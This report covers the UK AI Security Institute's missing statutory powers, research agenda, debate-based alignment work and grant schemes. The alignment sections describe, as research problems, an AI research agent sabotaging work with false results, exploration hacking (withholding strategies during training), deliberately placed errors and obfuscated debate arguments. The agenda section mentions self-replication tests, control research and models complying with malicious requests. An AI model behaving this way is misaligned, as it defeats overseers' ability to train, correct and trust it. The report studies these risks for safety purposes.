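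In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament would establish it and define its role. They called this a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. The plan left open the most important question, whether the institute would have the power to demand models, because an Act could make it independent without granting that power. Labour had separately promised in its election campaign to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

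The government's commitment to legislate then weakened. In March 2025, an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the junior minister, Clark (2025), restated the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful models. When an MP asked in July whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers, Clark replied for the department that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, and did not mention a bill. Baroness Lloyd took the same position in October.

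The government sounded more open to legislation in autumn 2026. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his Imperial College speech in October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety law in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. These included the lack of statutory powers for access to models and of any power to halt a deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

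It also acknowledged that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company under pressure from Washington might respond by launching later in Britain or not at all. A statute would give the institute more leverage with a reluctant company, but it would probably have helped much less in September, when the obstacle was the American government.

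On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He proposed no new legal powers for the institute, and by the start of December ministers had not given it the statutory footing they had planned two years earlier.

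## Choosing research questions and funding outside researchers

The institute has no legal powers and can exert influence only through its findings and its ability to persuade, so its choice of research questions matters a good deal. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and to risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens. Among possible solutions, it favors those that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver.

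AI-run cyberattacks on a power grid are a research topic that easily passes these tests. Biased software for sorting job applications is a less clear case, because it can hurt many people, but much simpler programs can also be biased, and a university can study them without secret information. The tests therefore favour security work even before specific projects are compared. They are also loose, since the institute calls them factors it draws on and did not publish their weights or a list of the topics it turned down.

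The institute expects its research to have an effect in three ways. It informs officials in the UK, the US and other governments, which it calls "state awareness". It turns findings into standards and protocols that developers and governments can share. It also works with AI companies as an independent technical partner, for instance by telling them about a weak safeguard. All three depend on others acting on the findings. The institute publishes some of its work, but informing the public is not one of the three.

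### What the agenda covers

The agenda has six risk areas:

- Cyber misuse means people using AI to attack computer systems. By May 2025 the institute had built more than 80 automated tests for it.
- Dual-use science means scientific ability that can do good but that people can also misuse.
- Criminal misuse covers other crimes. In one test, researchers send models many reworded requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and another model sorts the answers into refusals, weak help and substantial help.
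- Autonomous systems are models that could take harmful actions without meaningful human oversight. The institute built a set of 50 tasks to measure the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet.
- Societal resilience was new in 2025. It deals with what happens as AI spreads through society, such as people relying on it too much, AI agents destabilising a market by reacting to one another, or changes in the labour market threatening the economy.
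- Human influence covers manipulation, persuasion and emotional attachment to chatbots. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game in which a detective questions another player, who may be lying, to work out that player's gender.

The institute gives no details of its work on dual-use science and says that some of its methods are too sensitive to publish, as with its test results. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether it is asking the right questions in this area, one of the most dangerous.

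Two further programmes deal with measurement. The Science of Evaluations team challenges the methods and claims of the institute's own testers and of other organisations. The Capabilities Post-Training team tries to get the best performance out of a model by building better tools around it or training it further.

The rest of the agenda is about solutions. The safeguards team attacks companies' protections and looks for better ones. It published AgentHarm, a set of tests of whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, and found that leading models complied with malicious requests surprisingly often, even when nobody had tried to trick them. Control researchers look for ways to limit the harm an AI system could do even if its aims were bad, while alignment researchers try to stop it from having such aims.

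One study of human influence has since been published in *Science*, and Beaumont called it the institute's first paper in that journal. It used experiments with over 76,000 participants to investigate what makes conversational AI persuasive.

Persuasion studies need samples this large because the effects may be small. Suppose researchers split 76,000 people into two equal groups, let only one group talk to a persuasive chatbot, and then asked everyone whether they agreed with a policy. If about half of each group agreed, the margin of error on the difference would be 0.7 percentage points, small enough to detect a one-point shift. With 500 people in each group, the margin would be about six points, too large to detect that shift. A study that compares many versions of a chatbot has to use smaller groups, which makes its comparisons somewhat less precise.

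Even in a large experiment, participants know they are being studied, and the chatbot does not have to compete with friends, newspapers and other chatbots as it would outside. The agenda also leaves two related questions for later work: whether AI that uses images or sound is more persuasive, and how long-term relationships with a personalised chatbot affect people's preferences.

### Turning alignment into problems for other fields

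The alignment team started from the premise that nobody can reliably stop a sufficiently capable AI system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, a post the AI Security Institute published alongside the agenda, adds that alignment researchers struggle to tell which problem most needs solving, because the value of one person's work depends on what everyone else is doing. They tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect equally important ones.

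The team takes a promising alignment technique and sketches the safety case that a company relying on it would have to make. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Nobody can yet complete such an argument, so the sketch has gaps where evidence is missing. The team then tries to restate each gap as a problem that a specialist in another field, such as theoretical computer science, could work on without having to understand the whole argument, and looks for specialists to fund.

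Its main example is debate, the technique Irving is known for, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with software. One system writes a change to a program that is too long for a person to check. The other claims that a particular function gives a wrong answer. The first system defends the function step by step, and the second then attacks a single step, saying that the company uses a different version of some outside code than the manual describes. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program. Training rewards the winning system, in the hope that honesty is the best way to win.

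Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote the corresponding safety case. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. To argue that the agent is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game close to as well as anyone can play it.
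2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The company uses the system in a setting where that many errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments are a problem for the second claim. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult smaller claims, at least one of which is false. Its opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. The computation needed to make such an argument grows polynomially with the argument's size, while the computation needed to refute it can grow exponentially. For example, if an argument of size *n* takes *n*² steps to make and 2ⁿ steps to refute, a computer that does a billion steps a second would make an argument of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second but need about 40 trillion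 years to refute it. The problem also appeared in experiments with human debaters.

Stated this way, the gap in the safety case is a computational question of whether any debate rules let an honest player win without doing vastly more work than a dishonest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed such rules. One player, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability of being true. To win, the prover must pick a claim and show that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the argument contains a flaw that neither player can find, the estimator can give every claim a low probability and the prover cannot show which probability is wrong, so obfuscation no longer helps the prover win. They proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the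 prover's.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument works only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99.9% probability of being true, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but at 99% per claim this falls to 37%. A change of less than one percentage point in each estimate makes a likely conclusion unlikely, and human judgements are rarely that precise. The protocol is guaranteed to accept a true answer only if the prover can find a stable argument for it, meaning one whose conclusion still holds after small changes like these. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a limit on usefulness more than on safety, because the system would fail to answer some questions instead of answering them falsely. However, the protocol would be of little use if most questions worth asking had no stable argument.

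The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof. This is some evidence for the team's method. Once the problem was stated precisely in mathematics, academics outside the institute could find a mistake in the solution, which is much harder to do with a general argument that a model seems trustworthy.

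### What an asymptotic guarantee would prove

Results like this are meant to support what the team calls an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a process such as training will produce a system with some stated property, given enough resources, including time, good human data and a large enough neural network. For debate, the property would be that the system answers correctly except in a small fraction of cases.

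The proof would not show that any real training run had enough of these things. A model might also avoid trying a high-reward strategy during training so that the strategy was never reinforced. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument that it did not want humans to learn. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues listed several ideas for detecting it but wrote that they did not yet know how to rule it out.

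The guarantee also would not control which answers were wrong. A system that errs once in a thousand answers makes a thousand errors in a million answers. If those errors fell at random, most would probably do little damage, but a model that could choose when to fail could choose the thousand occasions that mattered most. This is why the safety case needs its fourth claim, and why the argument is much weaker where a single bad answer could be disastrous.

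The human judges may also be wrong in predictable ways that a debater learns to exploit. The team hoped to design a debate that could detect when such errors might change the result and report that it was uncertain. A commenter on the team's post doubted that anyone could define systematic human error precisely enough for this and did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. An advantage of dividing up the work is that some solutions would be useful even if debate fails. Solving exploration hacking, for example, would help almost any method that trains models with rewards.

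Experiments on debate have so far given mixed results. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges knew roughly the same things. They concluded that nobody could yet use their sketch to make a strong alignment argument.

In 2026 Irving and other members of the alignment team left to found Resolution, a non-profit based mainly in Berkeley, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They are still pursuing asymptotic guarantees. Proofs of such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

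The institute had helped to create a serious research programme and then lost many of the people running it. Resolution's founders said they had not joined an AI company partly because they "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as guaranteed and the rest as dependent on hiring and computing needs. The full sum is about £120 million, nearly twice the institute's yearly budget.

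### Three grant schemes

The institute announced its first grants at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The grants were for systemic AI safety, the study of risks that arise when AI is used widely across society. DIGIT reported that Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, would lead the programme, with the Alan Turing Institute and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body, as partners.

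Applications opened that October. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the total fund at £8.5 million, with £4 million for a first phase of around 20 projects worth up to £200,000 each. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both part of UKRI, ran the assessment. More than 300 applications arrived, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20.

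The institute's grants fund outside research that is very different from testing models for cyberattacks. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre is studying how to use AI safely in high-hazard industries. The Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-made disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them.

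The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million for universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* said the successful projects would be announced within 12 weeks, by the end of May. But the institute was still holding a webinar for applicants in June, and a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, invited applications until 1 August and gave a start date of April 2026. It is unclear which projects the fund supported. The institute normally paid grantees monthly in arrears, once they had reported on agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. This protects public money, but it means a small non-profit has to cover wages until the grant payment arrives.

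The Alignment Project is much larger and came directly from the alignment team's method. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, which had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before. By February 2026 the project's funding had reached £27 million.

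| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | £8.5 million | £5 million | £27 million by February 2026 |
| Per project | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1 million |
| Projects | 20 in the first phase | Unclear | 60 in the first round |

The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour and will apply their methods to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system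 in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

The institute could hardly have hired such people. A professor at Yale is unlikely to give up the post for a British civil-service salary, but may well spend part of a year on an interesting problem. Grants require no visas or security vetting, and they let the institute try 60 ideas at once and drop those that fail. The average award of £450,000 would employ one researcher at the top of the institute's pay scale for less than three years. But grantees do not automatically get the institute's access to unreleased models or secret information, so grants suit theory and open research much better than testing new models.

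OpenAI gave the project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support it. OpenAI said it wanted to support independent ideas that researchers could pursue outside the leading companies. The money pays for outside research, so the institute's testers don't depend on OpenAI for their salaries, but the institute now has one more reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it has to judge. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists in full. Even if he had no part in LawZero's award, the project needs clear public rules on who steps aside when roles overlap like this.

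In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. But the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The alignment team, which had run the project, was losing people to Resolution that same year.

It is too early to judge most of these grants by their results. The alignment grant winners learned of their awards only in February 2026. The systemic safety projects were due to run for a year from 2025, so their findings should be appearing by now, but it is unclear how much they have published or whether the remaining £4.5 million of that fund has been awarded. The high number of applications shows that researchers want the funding, but it will make AI safer only if someone uses their findings.

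### What the narrower remit leaves out

Critics of the institute's move towards security can point to harms that are already happening, such as AI systems treating people unfairly when they apply for a job, a loan or a benefit. The victims may never learn why they were refused, and companies have little reason to look for faults their customers have not noticed. The government used the same argument about incentives to justify the institute in 2023. It would also be hard to build a second team with the institute's expertise and early access to models just to study bias.

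Another objection is constitutional. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that ministers created the institute without legislation, and counts two shifts in its mandate within 15 months, first towards national security and then through its renaming. Because no law defined the remit, Kyle could drop one of the founding priorities without a vote in Parliament.

The government replied that other parts of DSIT would deal with bias, while Beaumont welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit". There is a good case for dividing the work this way, since the institute has few specialists and academics can examine bias in public products without its access to secret information. But the division protects people from bias only if someone else does that work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, the only scheme Kyle named, can fund better tools but cannot investigate a company's model.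 With DSIT gone, the work on bias now depends on whichever department has inherited it.

The institute's work still covers everyday harms. It added societal resilience to its agenda three months after the renaming, and it plans to study whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Its systemic grants include work on privacy, healthcare and the use of AI in local government decisions. However, discrimination is not among the six risk areas, and a university with a £200,000 grant can usually study a model only after the public has started using it.
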